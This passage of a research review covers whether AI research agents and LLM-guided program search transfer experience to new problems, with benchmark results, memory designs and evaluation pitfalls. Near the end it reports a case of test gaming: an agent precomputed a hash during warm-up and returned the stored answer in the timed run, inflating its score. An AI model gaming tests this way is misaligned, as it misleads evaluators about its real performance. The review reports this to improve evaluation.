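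This stage added 10.6 percentage points, about 3.5 times the standard error over repeated evaluations, though every evaluation used the same trained model. Two standard methods that assigned credit only at the end of a whole run finished at 56.1 and 60.6 percent, no better than imitation alone. So practice on many problems helped here, but only with rewards for individual experiments.

The gain doesn't depend on the scaffold used in training. In Claude Code, a general-purpose coding scaffold, the medal rate rose from 42.4 to 69.7 percent. Du and colleagues removed competitions that overlapped with the test set, but Jin and colleagues pointed out that related contests can still share solutions.

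Three further tests cover other kinds of work:

- On ten tasks from scientific papers, the trained model beat the published result by more than 10 percent on five, and the original model on none. This is less distant than it seems, because the training included scientific tasks built in the same way from other papers.
- Each model designed a scaffold to help a small, fixed language model answer mathematics competition questions. On questions from other years, accuracy was 23.3 percent with the original model's scaffold and 43.7 percent with the trained model's. A majority vote over five answers reached 24.8 percent. Each model designed only one scaffold.
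- On 12 tasks that required improving one algorithm in a larger research program, the average score rose from 0.322 to 0.425. The trained model won ten, tied one and lost one. A record this lopsided would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time, but four tasks supplied 87 percent of the total gain.

These results are better evidence of transfer than the averages in *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, but they don't show whether the model got better at choosing experiments or at carrying them out. Much of the reward is for code that runs, and general coding practice alone produced about a quarter of the rise in medals. The control suggested for ThetaEvolve, an equal reward for every valid result, would help distinguish these two kinds of improvement here too.

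In a competition to identify birds from recordings, the model before reinforcement learning raised its score from 0.60 to 0.88, while the final model went from 0.58 to 0.964. The final model's first attempt was no better, so the difference came from what it did after seeing results. This is only suggestive, because it is a single competition that the researchers chose as an illustration.

### One program for several problems

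Both of these methods require access to the model's weights. Gozeten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Multi-Task Optimization for LLM-Guided Program Discovery*, leave the weights alone and change what the search rewards. They give OpenEvolve a family of K related tasks and score each program p by its average over the family,

s_shared(p) = (s₁(p) + … + s_K(p)) / K.

For circle packing, the program takes the number of circles as input and must pack 20, 22, 24 and 26 circles. The researchers divide each score by a reference value so that the larger packings don't dominate the average. After this shared phase, a separate search adapts a program to each task.

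The comparison holds the total number of attempts fixed. If the shared phase uses S attempts and adapting to each of K tasks uses A, then each independent search gets B attempts, where S + KA = KB. With four tasks and 120 attempts, each independent search would get 30. A shared search could instead use 60 attempts on the whole family of tasks and 15 on each task, so each final program would benefit from 75 attempts rather than 30.

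The researchers tested eight families with five language models. The most reliable starting point for adaptation was the program from the shared phase that scored highest on the target task. Starting from it beat independent search in 35 of the 40 combinations of family and model and tied in one. Averaged over the models, scores rose from 0.63 to 0.75 on the Heilbronn problem and from 0.92 to 0.96 on circle packing. All four losses were on sorting routines and a puzzle about finding the right combination of components. On the puzzle, carrying over the whole archive beat independent search with every model, so keeping only one program can discard something useful.

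Thirty attempts is a very short search, and independent searches might catch up if they ran longer, although Gozeten and colleagues report similar trends with other budgets. The main comparison also lets the system see every target task during the shared phase. That suits someone with several known problems to solve, but it doesn't test learning from finished problems.

They report that the program with the best average score transferred robustly to tasks left out of the shared phase. This makes sense because a program that is best at 26 circles may depend on something peculiar to 26. They also report less overfitting on tasks with little data. A trick that exploits one task's examples raises the family average far less than a method that works on every task.

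*Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization using LLMs* goes further and allows no search on the new problem. It covers two families of problems, delivery routing and factory scheduling. Each family has four source problems, each with one extra constraint, such as delivery time windows or a limit on route length. The 12 unseen problems in each family have either none of these constraints or at least two.

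The system keeps a population of heuristics for each problem and decides which populations to combine by measuring how well they do on each other's problems. Let s(A → B) be the average cost of population A's heuristics on problem B. The transfer gap from A to B is

g(A → B) = max{0, (s(A → B) − s(B → B)) / s(B → B)}.

Suppose the heuristics for time windows reach an objective value of 1.00 on their own problem, where lower is better, and those for limited routes reach 1.10 on it, a gap of 10 percent. If the time-window heuristics are 4 percent worse than the limited-route heuristics on the limited-route problem, the average gap is 7 percent. The system prefers pairs with a lower average gap. It tests new heuristics for a combined problem only on the source problems, and at the end it selects four that complement each other.

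On the unseen routing problems, the approach had an average cost of 22.11, compared with 22.55 for the best competing method and 23.69 for a rule that always visits the nearest allowed customer. The standard deviations over three runs were 0.43 and 0.57 for the two evolved methods, so the lead over the competitor could be due to chance. On scheduling, the lead was smaller in percentage terms, at 1,474 against 1,487, but the results varied less. In a larger test with ten runs, the approach significantly improved two existing search methods on scheduling.

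These scores use the best of the four heuristics, chosen on the test data. This is less of a flaw than it sounds, since a user could run all four on a real problem and keep the lowest-cost solution. Measuring transfer gaps seems to add little, at least for scheduling, where randomly chosen pairs gave an average cost of 1,475.

Combining known constraints is a modest form of novelty. One program can sensibly include both a rule that favours customers who are about to close and a rule that saves distance, but neither rule would help with a GPU kernel. In both studies, a broader solution carries over to new problems, but the model that searches for it does not get better at searching.

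### Moving search rules between problems

In *Large Language Model–Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether rules for controlling a search transfer separately from knowledge about the problem. They used a language model to evolve seven components of an algorithm that improves a route by repeatedly removing part of it and rebuilding that part. Some components deal with the route itself, such as which stops to remove. Four control the search by deciding which removal or rebuilding rule to use, how to rate those rules, how much of the route to remove, and when to accept a worse route.

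The control components can run on different problems, so the researchers swapped them between the travelling salesman problem and a delivery problem with limited vehicle capacity. The table shows the percentage gap to the best known solutions, averaged over four versions of the evolved algorithm (lower is better).

| Problem | Budget | Hand-designed algorithm | Control evolved on this problem | Control from the other problem |
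|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 1,000 iterations | 2.44 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Travelling salesman | 10,000 iterations | 1.22 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Travelling salesman | 60 seconds | 4.73 | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Delivery | 1,000 iterations | 6.33 | 1.20 | 2.34 |
| Delivery | 10,000 iterations | 2.50 | 0.58 | 1.54 |
| Delivery | 60 seconds | 5.30 | 1.07 | 2.46 |

Rules from the delivery problem worked fairly well on the travelling salesman problem. With a 60-second limit, two of the four versions did better with these rules than with their own, partly because these rules ran faster. Using rules from the travelling salesman problem on the delivery problem widened the gap by 51 to 216 percent, depending on the version and budget.

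Yu and colleagues suggest that control rules evolved under more constraints generalise better. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one pair of problems. A symmetric similarity score would miss the difference between the two directions of transfer, so anyone reusing a search procedure should test the direction they need.

Every version with borrowed rules still beat the hand-designed algorithm. This doesn't show that the borrowed rules were useful, because the other components were apparently still the ones evolved for the target problem. A fairer comparison would combine those components with the hand-written control rules.

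The study includes part of that comparison. On the delivery problem, with 1,000 iterations, replacing any one evolved control component with its hand-written version widened the gap by at most 49 percent. Borrowing all four components from the travelling salesman problem widened it by 51 to 160 percent. The hand-written rules may therefore have been better than the borrowed ones, which would make this negative transfer. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since they use different sets of routes and the first replaces only one component at a time.

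### Systems that rewrite their own search

The rules that Yu and colleagues moved are part of the evolved routing algorithm. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead evolves the rules of the discovery system itself. A strategy in EvoX is code that picks the parent program, chooses other programs to show the model, and decides whether to ask for a small refinement, a structural change or an unrestricted edit.

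Each strategy runs for a window of W attempts, usually a tenth of the budget. If the best score rises by less than a threshold in that window, a language model writes a new strategy. The model receives the results of earlier strategies and a description of the current programs, including how widely their scores vary and how long ago the last real improvement came.

To find a program that filters a noisy signal, EvoX first chose programs at random, then briefly refined only the best one. Neither worked for long. It next paired programs with different strengths, such as a smooth filter that reacted slowly and one that reacted quickly, and the score rose by 0.119. It later switched to structural changes, which added 0.056, and finally to refinement, which added 0.022. The final score was 34 percent higher than with random selection throughout.

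EvoX had a better average score than OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve on seven of eight mathematical problems, over three runs per problem with Gemini 3 Pro writing the solutions. This is evidence that adapting the strategy during a run helps. But every run starts with random selection and an empty record of strategies, so EvoX carries nothing from one problem to the next.

A builder could keep the record for later problems, but the strategies that helped differed between problems. Refinement helped most on the Heilbronn problem, whereas circle packing improved first through unrestricted edits and then through structural changes. A single favourite strategy would therefore transfer poorly. A rule that links strategies to situations, such as trying structural changes when many programs have similar scores, is more likely to help on a new problem.

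The scores that EvoX gives its strategies would also need adjusting. If the best score rises from s to s + Δ during a window, the strategy earns

J = Δ × log(1 + s) / √W.

With W = 10, raising a circle-packing score from 2.60 to 2.626 counts as a gain of about 0.011, while raising a transaction-scheduling score from 4,000 to 4,040 counts as about 105. Both are 1 percent improvements, but the second counts 10,000 times as much. In a shared record, strategies from problems with large scores would always look best, so the gains must first be converted to a common scale.

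*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) and *Hyperagents* (2026) describe systems that could carry more from one problem to the next, because they keep improved versions of an agent as well as its solutions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent modifies its own code. Its main task is also coding, so getting better at the task can make it better at modifying itself. *Hyperagents* points out that this may not hold in other fields. For example, an agent that gets better at judging legal arguments won't obviously get better at rewriting its own code.

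A hyperagent combines two parts in one editable program. One part does the task, and the other, the meta agent, writes the next version of the whole program, including its own code. The system can therefore change how it makes later improvements, for instance by starting to record the results of each change.

To find out whether such a system has learned something general, a builder would have to test the two parts separately. If the meta agent has improved while working on circle packing, the builder could pair it with a fresh, unimproved task agent for writing GPU kernels, and pair the original meta agent with an identical task agent. If the first pair improved faster with the same number of attempts, the system would have learned something about making improvements, not just a better packing program. What it learned might still be know-how, since a meta agent that writes fewer broken versions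 would also improve the task agent faster.

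## Testing whether experience helps on the next problem

The basic test is to compare a system's results on a new problem with and without its earlier experience, whether that experience is stored in cards, weights or search rules. The details of the test matter because a system can seem to have learned when it has only started faster or recognised a dataset.

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built in early 2026, is a simple loop for a single machine learning problem. An agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs by itself) changes one file of code that trains a small language model, runs each experiment for a fixed time, and checks a single metric. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11 percent. But a new session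 on another problem would normally start without any memory of those experiments.

Qin and colleagues put several such loops in a row in a test environment called Continual AutoResearch. They tested Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-Sol from OpenAI, and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, with 30 minutes per problem. A builder can follow roughly the same protocol:

1. Choose a stream of problems that share something a system could learn, but not a solution.
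2. Hide the names of the problems.
3. Run the stream twice with the same budget, once with a persistent agent and once with an agent that resets before each problem.
4. Score the solutions on data that the agent never sees.
5. Compare relevant lessons with irrelevant ones and with none.
6. Repeat the runs, preferably with the problems in different orders.
7. Vary the budget.

Qin and colleagues did all of this except change the order, though they carried out some steps with only one agent or one family of problems.

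### Choosing the problems

Continual AutoResearch has 41 problems in nine families.

| Family (number of problems) | What carries over | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared latent (5) | A few hidden factors behind 150 measured features | Which factors matter |
| Shared sparse (5) | A small pool of relevant features | Which of them matter |
| Shared regime (5) | A switch that selects between two rules | The rules |
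| Symbolic regression (5) | Changes of variables that simplify a formula | The formula |
| Electricity transformers (4) | The type of equipment and its cycles | Station and sampling frequency |
| Traffic networks (4) | Daily and weekly cycles | Sensors and time period |
| Energy systems (5) | Good forecasting practice | Source of the data |
| Tables of real-world data (5) | Good research practice | Almost everything else |
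| Kaggle competitions (3) | Good research practice | Almost everything else |

The fourth formula in the symbolic regression family contains a cubic term, which breaks a symmetry that an agent may have come to expect from the earlier formulas. The formula is a useful test because an agent that assumes the symmetry without checking will do worse on it.

The shared-regime family is flawed because an agent could do well by reusing an old model. According to the published formulas, problems 1, 3 and 5 use one pair of rules and problems 2 and 4 use another, so three of the four later problems repeat rules that the agent has already worked with. Persistent agents' first solutions improved by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale in this family, more than in any other.

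How much the problems should have in common depends on the purpose of the test. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares "compositional" streams, designed so that later tasks can reuse parts of earlier solutions, with "naive" streams, which don't guarantee any reuse. The compositional streams separated memory designs more clearly than the naive ones, which did little to distinguish them. Memory often brought only small gains on naive streams and held-out tasks, and sometimes made results worse. A builder therefore needs a compositional stream to test whether a system can reuse experience and a more natural one to measure how often reuse helps in practice.

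*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has stricter requirements. Performance must start well below the maximum, the problems must share structure that a model can't know from its training, and the environment must provide feedback from which an agent can learn that structure. These conditions make it easier to attribute a gain to experience. In one of the six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, in which some prices are in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. But knowing which prices are in cents is useful only for that database, so even a large gain would be little evidence of research judgment.

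### Running the pairs

In Continual AutoResearch, the persistent agent keeps its conversation, files and results, while the reset agent starts each problem with a new session and an empty workspace. Both get the same data and time limit.

Neither agent has any experience on the first problem in each family, so that problem serves as a check on luck. Leaving out these nine problems gives 32 on which experience could help. On the three synthetic families, persistent agents other than Sonnet 4.6 had a larger average lead on every later problem than on the first. This is consistent with accumulating experience, but all the comparisons use the same first problems, so bad luck for the persistent agents there would make every later lead look like growth.

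The researchers replaced the datasets' names with neutral ones because an agent that recognises a public benchmark may apply a solution it remembers from training. This helps, but an agent might still recognise the columns or the data.

Giving a persistent agent and a reset agent the same time limit doesn't mean they use the same resources. The persistent agent may have to process a longer conversation at every step, and the limit excludes the time it spent on earlier problems. Excluding that time is fine if someone needed to solve those problems anyway. If the builder ran them only to collect lessons, a fair comparison would also give the reset agent that extra time.

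### Three measures of improvement

The agents could check their solutions on development data but couldn't see their scores on the hidden test data. After each run, the evaluator scored every submission and converted the result to a reward between 0 and 1. For classification, the reward was usually the accuracy or a similar score. For forecasting, it was 1/(1 + e), where e is the typical error measured in standard deviations of the training data. For formulas, it was 1/(2 − R²), where an R² of 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

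Qin and colleagues then compared three quantities:

- The first-solution reward is the reward of the first valid submission.
- The final reward is the reward of the submission that the agent selects in the end.
- The area under the best-so-far curve is U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ b(t) dt, where B is the time budget and b(t) is the highest reward among the valid submissions up to time t. Before the first valid submission, b(t) is zero.

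Each gain is 100 times the persistent agent's value minus the reset agent's value.

Suppose a reset agent reaches 0.70 at minute 12 and 0.80 at minute 24, while a persistent agent reaches 0.72 at minute 3 and 0.80 at minute 24. The areas are

reset: (12 × 0 + 12 × 0.70 + 6 × 0.80) / 30 = 0.44

persistent: (3 × 0 + 21 × 0.72 + 6 × 0.80) / 30 = 0.664.

The area gain is 22.4 points, although the first solution is only 2 points better and the final solution is no better. Starting nine minutes sooner accounts for 21.6 of the 22.4 points.

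A useless solution can also produce a large area. A forecast that always predicts the average has a reward of about 0.5. An agent that submitted this forecast after a minute and then stopped would have an area of 0.483, above the reset agent's 0.44. Starting the curve at the reward of a simple baseline would be better than starting it at zero. With a baseline of 0.5, the gain in the example falls from 22.4 to 7.4 points.

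### Faster starts

The table shows the average gains across the 32 problems, weighting each family equally. The ± figures are standard errors calculated from the family averages, because problems in the same family are too similar to treat as fully independent.

| Agent | Final reward after a reset (out of 100) | First-solution gain | Final gain | Area gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | −1.0 | −0.8 ± 0.6 | +6.1 ± 2.8 |
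| Opus 5 | 79.9 | +1.3 | −0.9 ± 0.9 | +7.5 ± 7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +1.8 | +0.4 ± 1.5 | +21.3 ± 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +0.2 ± 0.7 | +3.0 ± 5.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.0 | +7.6 ± 4.7 | +20.9 ± 6.3 |

All five agents had a positive area gain, from 3.0 to 21.3 points, but only the gains for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 are clearly larger than the noise. The figure for Opus 5 may be too low, because competing load on the machine affected its runs on the Kaggle competitions. Without those competitions, its gain would be 14.0 points.

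The persistent agents' advantage shrank during each run. Averaged across agents, their best solution was ahead by 24.0 points after a quarter of the budget, 15.7 after half, 6.5 after three-quarters, and 1.2 at the end.

Almost all of the area gain comes from starting sooner. If experience only saved time before the first valid submission, the area gain would be roughly the minutes saved times the reward, divided by 30. For Kimi K3, using the reset agent's final reward, this gives 9.2 × 73.1 / 30 ≈ 22.4 points, close to the actual gain of 21.3.

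| Agent | Minutes saved | Gain expected from time saved | Actual area gain | Gain with the delay removed | Gain with first-solution quality also removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| Opus 5 | 3.4 | 9.1 | 7.5 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.2 | 22.4 | 21.3 | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 | +0.5 | −3.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.6 | 20.2 | 20.9 | +6.6 | −0.2 |

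For the last two columns, Qin and colleagues started each agent's curve at its first valid solution, then also subtracted that solution's reward. After both steps, no persistent agent is ahead. The second step slightly disadvantages persistent agents, because a better first solution leaves less room for improvement. Still, there is no sign that experience made the agents better at improving a solution once they had one. From its first solution to its best, Sonnet 4.6 gained 4.2 points with experience and 4.1 without it. GPT-5.4 gained 1.1 with experience and 5.3 without.

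The better starts don't so far show that judgment transferred, because reusing code could have the same effect, though choosing a good first approach can take judgment too. On one of the electricity problems, Sonnet 4.6 recognised the structure of the previous problem and reused its whole forecasting program. It refitted the models and dropped one that did badly on the new data, which shows that it checked what it was reusing. Its first solution had an error of 0.532, while the reset agent started at 0.625 and ended at 0.596. Reusing the program also gave Sonnet a better final result.

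### Final results and ceiling effects

Sonnet 4.6 was the only agent with a substantial gain in final reward, at 7.6 points. Two families, symbolic regression and energy systems, accounted for 87 percent of that gain, and the average gain over the other seven families was 1.2 points. The overall gain had a standard error of 4.7 points, so it could be due to chance.

The two agents with the highest rewards after a reset, GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 5, gained the least from experience. Qin and colleagues suggest that stronger agents have less room to improve. This ceiling effect is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi K3 and GPT-5.4 started only about 3 points above Sonnet 4.6 and gained almost nothing. A ceiling also can't explain the two losses, although they are small enough to be noise.

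Some of the pattern could come from the way the gain is calculated. The gain is the persistent agent's reward minus the reset agent's, so an agent that happens to do badly in its reset runs will look both weaker and better at learning. A builder can avoid this by running the reset agent twice on every problem, then using one set of results to rank the agents and the other to calculate their gains.

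Asawa and colleagues adjust for the available room by dividing the gain by its largest possible value:

normalised gain = (persistent − reset) / (maximum − reset).

Dividing the gain by the room left for improvement makes an increase from 0.70 to 0.76 equal to one from 0.90 to 0.92, since both are 20 percent if the maximum is 1. For Sonnet 4.6 in Continual AutoResearch, the result would be 7.6 / 29.7, or about 26 percent. This calculation assumes that the maximum is achievable, but the answers in the synthetic problems contain random noise, so no agent could score 100 on them and the real room for improvement is smaller.

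### Relevant lessons, irrelevant lessons and none

To test written lessons separately from everything else a persistent agent keeps, Qin and colleagues started every problem in the energy family in a new session and passed on only memory cards. Each card listed a claim, the evidence for it, the agent's confidence in it, when it applied, recommended actions and how it could fail.

Some agents got the cards from earlier problems in the same family, some got cards from an unrelated stream, and some got none. The unrelated cards serve as a control because any cards might make an agent work more carefully. The table shows average differences over four problems.

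| Agent | First solution, relevant minus irrelevant | Area, relevant minus irrelevant | Final, relevant minus irrelevant | Final, relevant minus none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | +2.6 | −15.5 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +3.9 | −27.3 | −3.2 | +0.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −2.9 | +25.6 | −0.2 | +14.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.9 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +5.0 |

Irrelevant cards helped about as much as cards with lessons from earlier energy problems. The lessons raised Sonnet 4.6's final reward by 14.7 points and the irrelevant cards raised it by 14.9. For GPT-5.4, the lessons added 5.0 points and the irrelevant cards 4.8. Without the irrelevant cards as a control, these gains would have been credited to the lessons. In EvoMem's ablation, however, random cards hardly helped.

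The irrelevant cards may have done so well for several reasons. At least some came from other forecasting problems, such as weekly health data and daily exchange rates, so they may have contained good general advice. The card format could also have prompted the agents to plan and check their work. Or the agents without cards may have been unlucky, which would raise both gains by the same amount.

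For three of the four agents, relevant cards improved the first solution but reduced the area. In a solar power problem, relevant cards suggested combining a repeating seasonal pattern with a correction for the remaining error. The GPT agent found that the period on the cards was wrong for the new data and replaced it. Its first solution had an error of 0.545, compared with 1.406 with irrelevant cards. By the end, the gap had narrowed, with errors of 0.413 and 0.477 respectively.

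*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) reports a larger test of relevance, using coding agents that repair programs. The agent stores skills by type of task and retrieves only those for the current type. Over 27 pairs of streams in random order, its average performance was 0.063 higher than with one shared memory and 0.055 higher than with no learning, so the shared memory was slightly worse than none. Relevance clearly mattered here, perhaps because the same types of task kept coming back.

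### How experience led agents astray

On another energy problem, Sonnet 4.6 received 21 cards from earlier problems. It treated them as descriptions of its exact dataset and adopted the type of model they recommended. It produced a valid solution in 9.2 minutes and finished with an error of 0.588. With 21 irrelevant cards, it took 21.4 minutes to produce a valid solution, but it explored more widely and finished with an error of 0.543. With no cards, the error was 0.538. The agent given cards from earlier problems anchored on an old answer because the new problem looked similar.

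Opus 5 applied a sensible lesson too strongly. In its first Kaggle competition, it started a long set of experiments before saving any solution and ran out of time. It then wrote itself a rule to submit something valid within about three minutes, but the rule should also have covered how to use the remaining 27 minutes. In a later competition, it followed the rule, trained a small model on part of the data, and made only two valid submissions. It scored 0.978, where 1 is perfect, while the reset agent trained 11 neural networks and scored 0.998.

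*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports similar failures in coding agents, including misleading memories that only look relevant and false confidence from superficial checks.

Agents also lost good solutions by overfitting, or fitting the development data so closely that performance on new data gets worse. Kimi K3 used search tools from earlier problems to find a simple formula in 7.3 minutes. The formula had an R² of 0.961 on the development data and 0.593 on the hidden data, part of which lay outside the range the agent could see. Kimi then added terms, which raised the development score to 0.9998 and lowered the hidden score to −1.354.

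GPT-5.6-Sol did something similar on an energy problem. It reused an earlier method and after 4.5 minutes had a solution with a hidden error of 0.545. Further tuning reduced the development error from 0.453 to 0.417, but the solution it selected had a hidden error of 1.049, about twice the reset agent's 0.523. The persistent agent's area gain was 55.0 points but its final gain was −16.9, because the area counts good solutions even if the agent later discards them.

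Experience doesn't seem to make this kind of mistake more common. Qin and colleagues measured how much reward agents lost by not selecting their best submission, and the average loss differed by at most 1.3 points between persistent and reset agents. A system could make the mistake less likely by keeping the simpler solution unless the new one also scores higher on several different splits of the data.

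### Repeating the runs and varying the budget

Because of the cost, Qin and colleagues repeated the full comparison only for GPT-5.6-Sol, which they ran three times in total. Its first-solution and final gains varied by at most 0.75 points, but its area gain varied by up to 7.14 points. They call this variation small relative to the overall effects. It is small compared with the area gains of Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6, but it is larger than those of GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.4 and nearly as large as that of Opus 5. All five agents had positive gains, which is some evidence of a real effect. If the gains were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, all five would be positive only 3 percent of the time.

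The order of the problems can also affect the result, because a lesson from an early problem might help or hurt performance on the next one. Asawa and colleagues averaged over five runs per task, possibly in different orders, while Qin and colleagues used one fixed order.

Qin and colleagues tested the effect of the budget by giving GPT-5.6-Sol 15, 30 or 60 minutes per shared-regime problem, with three repetitions each. With more time, the first-solution gain grew, while the area and final gains shrank. This fits the idea that a reset agent can catch up if it has long enough. However, the longer budget also applied to the earlier problems, so the persistent agent had more experience to use. Holding the budget for the earlier problems fixed and varying it only for the last one would separate these effects. Using a family that doesn't repeat its rules would also be better.

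More experience didn't clearly help either. GPT-5.4 attempted the same weather forecasting problem after two, four or six earlier problems. Its first solution was better than a fresh agent's by 3.6, 5.5 and 5.3 points, respectively, but its final solution was never better. After six problems, its area was 31.4 points lower than the fresh agent's, about the drop expected from starting 13 minutes later. Each condition had only one run.

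The streams in Continual AutoResearch contain just three to five problems, so they can't show what happens after hundreds of problems, when an agent has to compress or delete most of its history.

### Longer problems

If reset agents catch up when given enough time, lessons should matter less on problems with longer time limits. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Final Scores* on problems with limits of 2 to 12 hours, such as speeding up programs and writing GPU kernels. Each model wrote a page of lessons from its best run on one problem, then applied those lessons to other problems in the same category. The test covered 19 new problems in total, with three runs each.

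On a scale from 0 to 1, the average final score rose by 0.093 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.063 for GPT-5.5 and 0.040 for GLM-5.2. It hardly changed for Opus 4.7 (+0.001) and fell for Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.017). These gains are larger than most of the final gains in Continual AutoResearch, even though the budgets are much longer.

Part of the difference may come from how the researchers chose the problems. They kept only those on which every model had room to improve, but used the same runs to choose the problems and as the baseline for measuring gains. A problem was more likely to qualify if a model had been unlucky on it, and that model would then tend to score higher on the next run even without lessons. Running new baselines after choosing the problems would remove this bias.

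Most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain may come from greater reliability. Without lessons, 13 of its 57 runs scored zero, but none did when it was given lessons about checking constraints and undoing bad changes. If those 13 runs had averaged 0.41 instead, that alone would explain the whole gain.

One of Gemini's lessons led it to cheat on a problem about computing a cryptographic hash faster. It calculated the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored result during the timed run, which raised its best score by 0.620 without making the computation any faster. If that gain is counted as zero, Gemini's average difference in best score changes from +0.003 to about −0.03. Hidden test data doesn't prevent this kind of cheating, so someone should read the code behind any unusually large gain.

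The two studies of memory design also seem to disagree. Li and colleagues found that extracted lessons worked better than access to the complete earlier workspace for all three models they tested. In *Continual Learning Bench*, keeping the whole conversation often worked better than keeping notes. Sonnet 4.6 had a normalised gain of 25.4 percent with the full conversation, the highest of any system, and 18.2 percent with notes. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 20.1 and 7.8 percent. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with notes, and Mem0, which retrieves selected memories, matched the full conversation for GPT-5.4.

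This is probably because the problems in *Continual Learning Bench* share an environment, so small details from earlier problems are often useful again. On a different kind of problem, most of these details are a distraction. Asawa and colleagues also measured the gain on the first problem after the environment changes. The gain was close to zero for GPT-5.4 with the full conversation, which suggests that its experience helped mainly on further problems in the same environment.

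Li and colleagues also tested memory within a problem. Halfway through a run, they restarted the agent with the same program but without its conversation, notes or code comments, then compared its next version with that of an agent that had kept everything. This separates the effect of the agent's memory from the effect of the saved program, which the FunSearch and AlphaEvolve ablations didn't do. Memory improved the next version for six of the seven models, by an average of 0.036 to 0.145.

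Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models that benefited most from memory within a problem, but its average score fell when it applied lessons from earlier work to a new problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro benefited in both tests. The comparison is imperfect because the agents kept their full history within a problem but carried only a page of lessons to the next. Still, Gemini's results are direct evidence that a model can use its experience well on one problem without doing better on the next.

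## Telling research judgment apart from speed and technical know-how

When experience does help on a new problem, the agent may be choosing better experiments or may only know its tools better. *Memory Transfer Learning* examined which of these explained its coding agents' gains.

### What carried over between coding tasks

The study covered six collections of coding tasks, ranging from short exercises to repairs of large software projects and machine learning research. An agent running on GPT-5-mini first attempted the tasks without help. The model then wrote up each attempt in four formats: the raw commands with their output, a list of reusable steps, a summary of why the attempt succeeded or failed, and a short general "insight" that mentions no specific files. For each new task, the agent received three of these write-ups as memories, all from other collections. A task counted as solved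 if at least one of three tries succeeded.

All four formats helped on average. Insights helped most, raising the share of solved tasks from 52.3 to 56.0 percent, or from about 257 to 275 of 491 tasks. The largest gain was 8.3 percentage points on the machine learning tasks, but the published rates there fit a set of only 12 tasks, so the gain is a single task. With two other models, insights raised the overall rate by 2.6 and 1.8 points.

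GPT-5 then classified how the memory had helped on each task that the agent had solved only with insights. Algorithmic strategy accounted for 5.5 percent of the gains. Most of the rest came from working habits, such as inspecting code before editing it, making small changes, keeping to the required output format, and writing tests when the task supplies none. In one case, the agent had learned from programming exercises to check its fixes with a quick test, which helped it repair Django, a large web framework.

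The 5.5 percent figure is rough because a language model did the sorting, the net gain was only 18 tasks, and the agent might have solved some of them with three more tries anyway. But other evidence also suggests that the memories contained general know-how. For example, GPT-5-mini's insights helped DeepSeek V3.2, whose success rate per try rose from 48.6 to 50.1 percent on three of the collections.

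A habit such as testing before submitting is useful, but it applies to every idea equally, so it doesn't help an agent decide which idea to test. The 5.5 percent doesn't measure research judgment, because most of these tasks involve little choice between experiments, and an agent can know a clever algorithm and still choose experiments badly.

### Predicting which papers get cited

A direct test of judgment has the model make a choice without carrying it out. Tong and colleagues showed models the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period and had them predict which had more citations. They trained models on 720,341 such pairs using reinforcement learning. The table shows the accuracy of a model with 30 billion parameters.

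| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the same years as the training pairs | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Conference submissions, compared by reviewers' scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Physics papers, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Mathematics papers, after training only on computer science | 79.9% | 83.3% |

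Some of what the model learned carried over between fields. Training on computer science alone improved its accuracy in physics by 6.5 points, about two-fifths of the 16.8-point gain from training on all fields.

Some of the improvement may be in consistency, though. An answer counted only if the model chose the same paper after the researchers swapped the order, so random guessing would score 25 percent. The smallest model scored 5.3 percent before training, so it must often have chosen a paper by its position in the pair. It scored 61.9 percent afterwards, and much of that rise must come from losing this bias.

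Citations measure what other researchers noticed and used, not what was right. A flawed paper can attract many citations, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that an important one may attract few for years. The prediction is also made after the research is done, from an abstract that usually reports the results. A model could be good at this task and still be unable to predict which experiments will work. Tong and colleagues also trained a model to propose follow-up ideas. Other language models chose its ideas over the untrained model's in 81.5 percent of comparisons, but nobody tested the ideas by experiment.

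### Matching what researchers did next

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, moved the choice to an earlier stage. They gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. A language model then compared the proposals with papers published in those areas between January and August 2026. It checked separately whether a proposal and a paper shared a problem, a motivation, an approach and a research plan.

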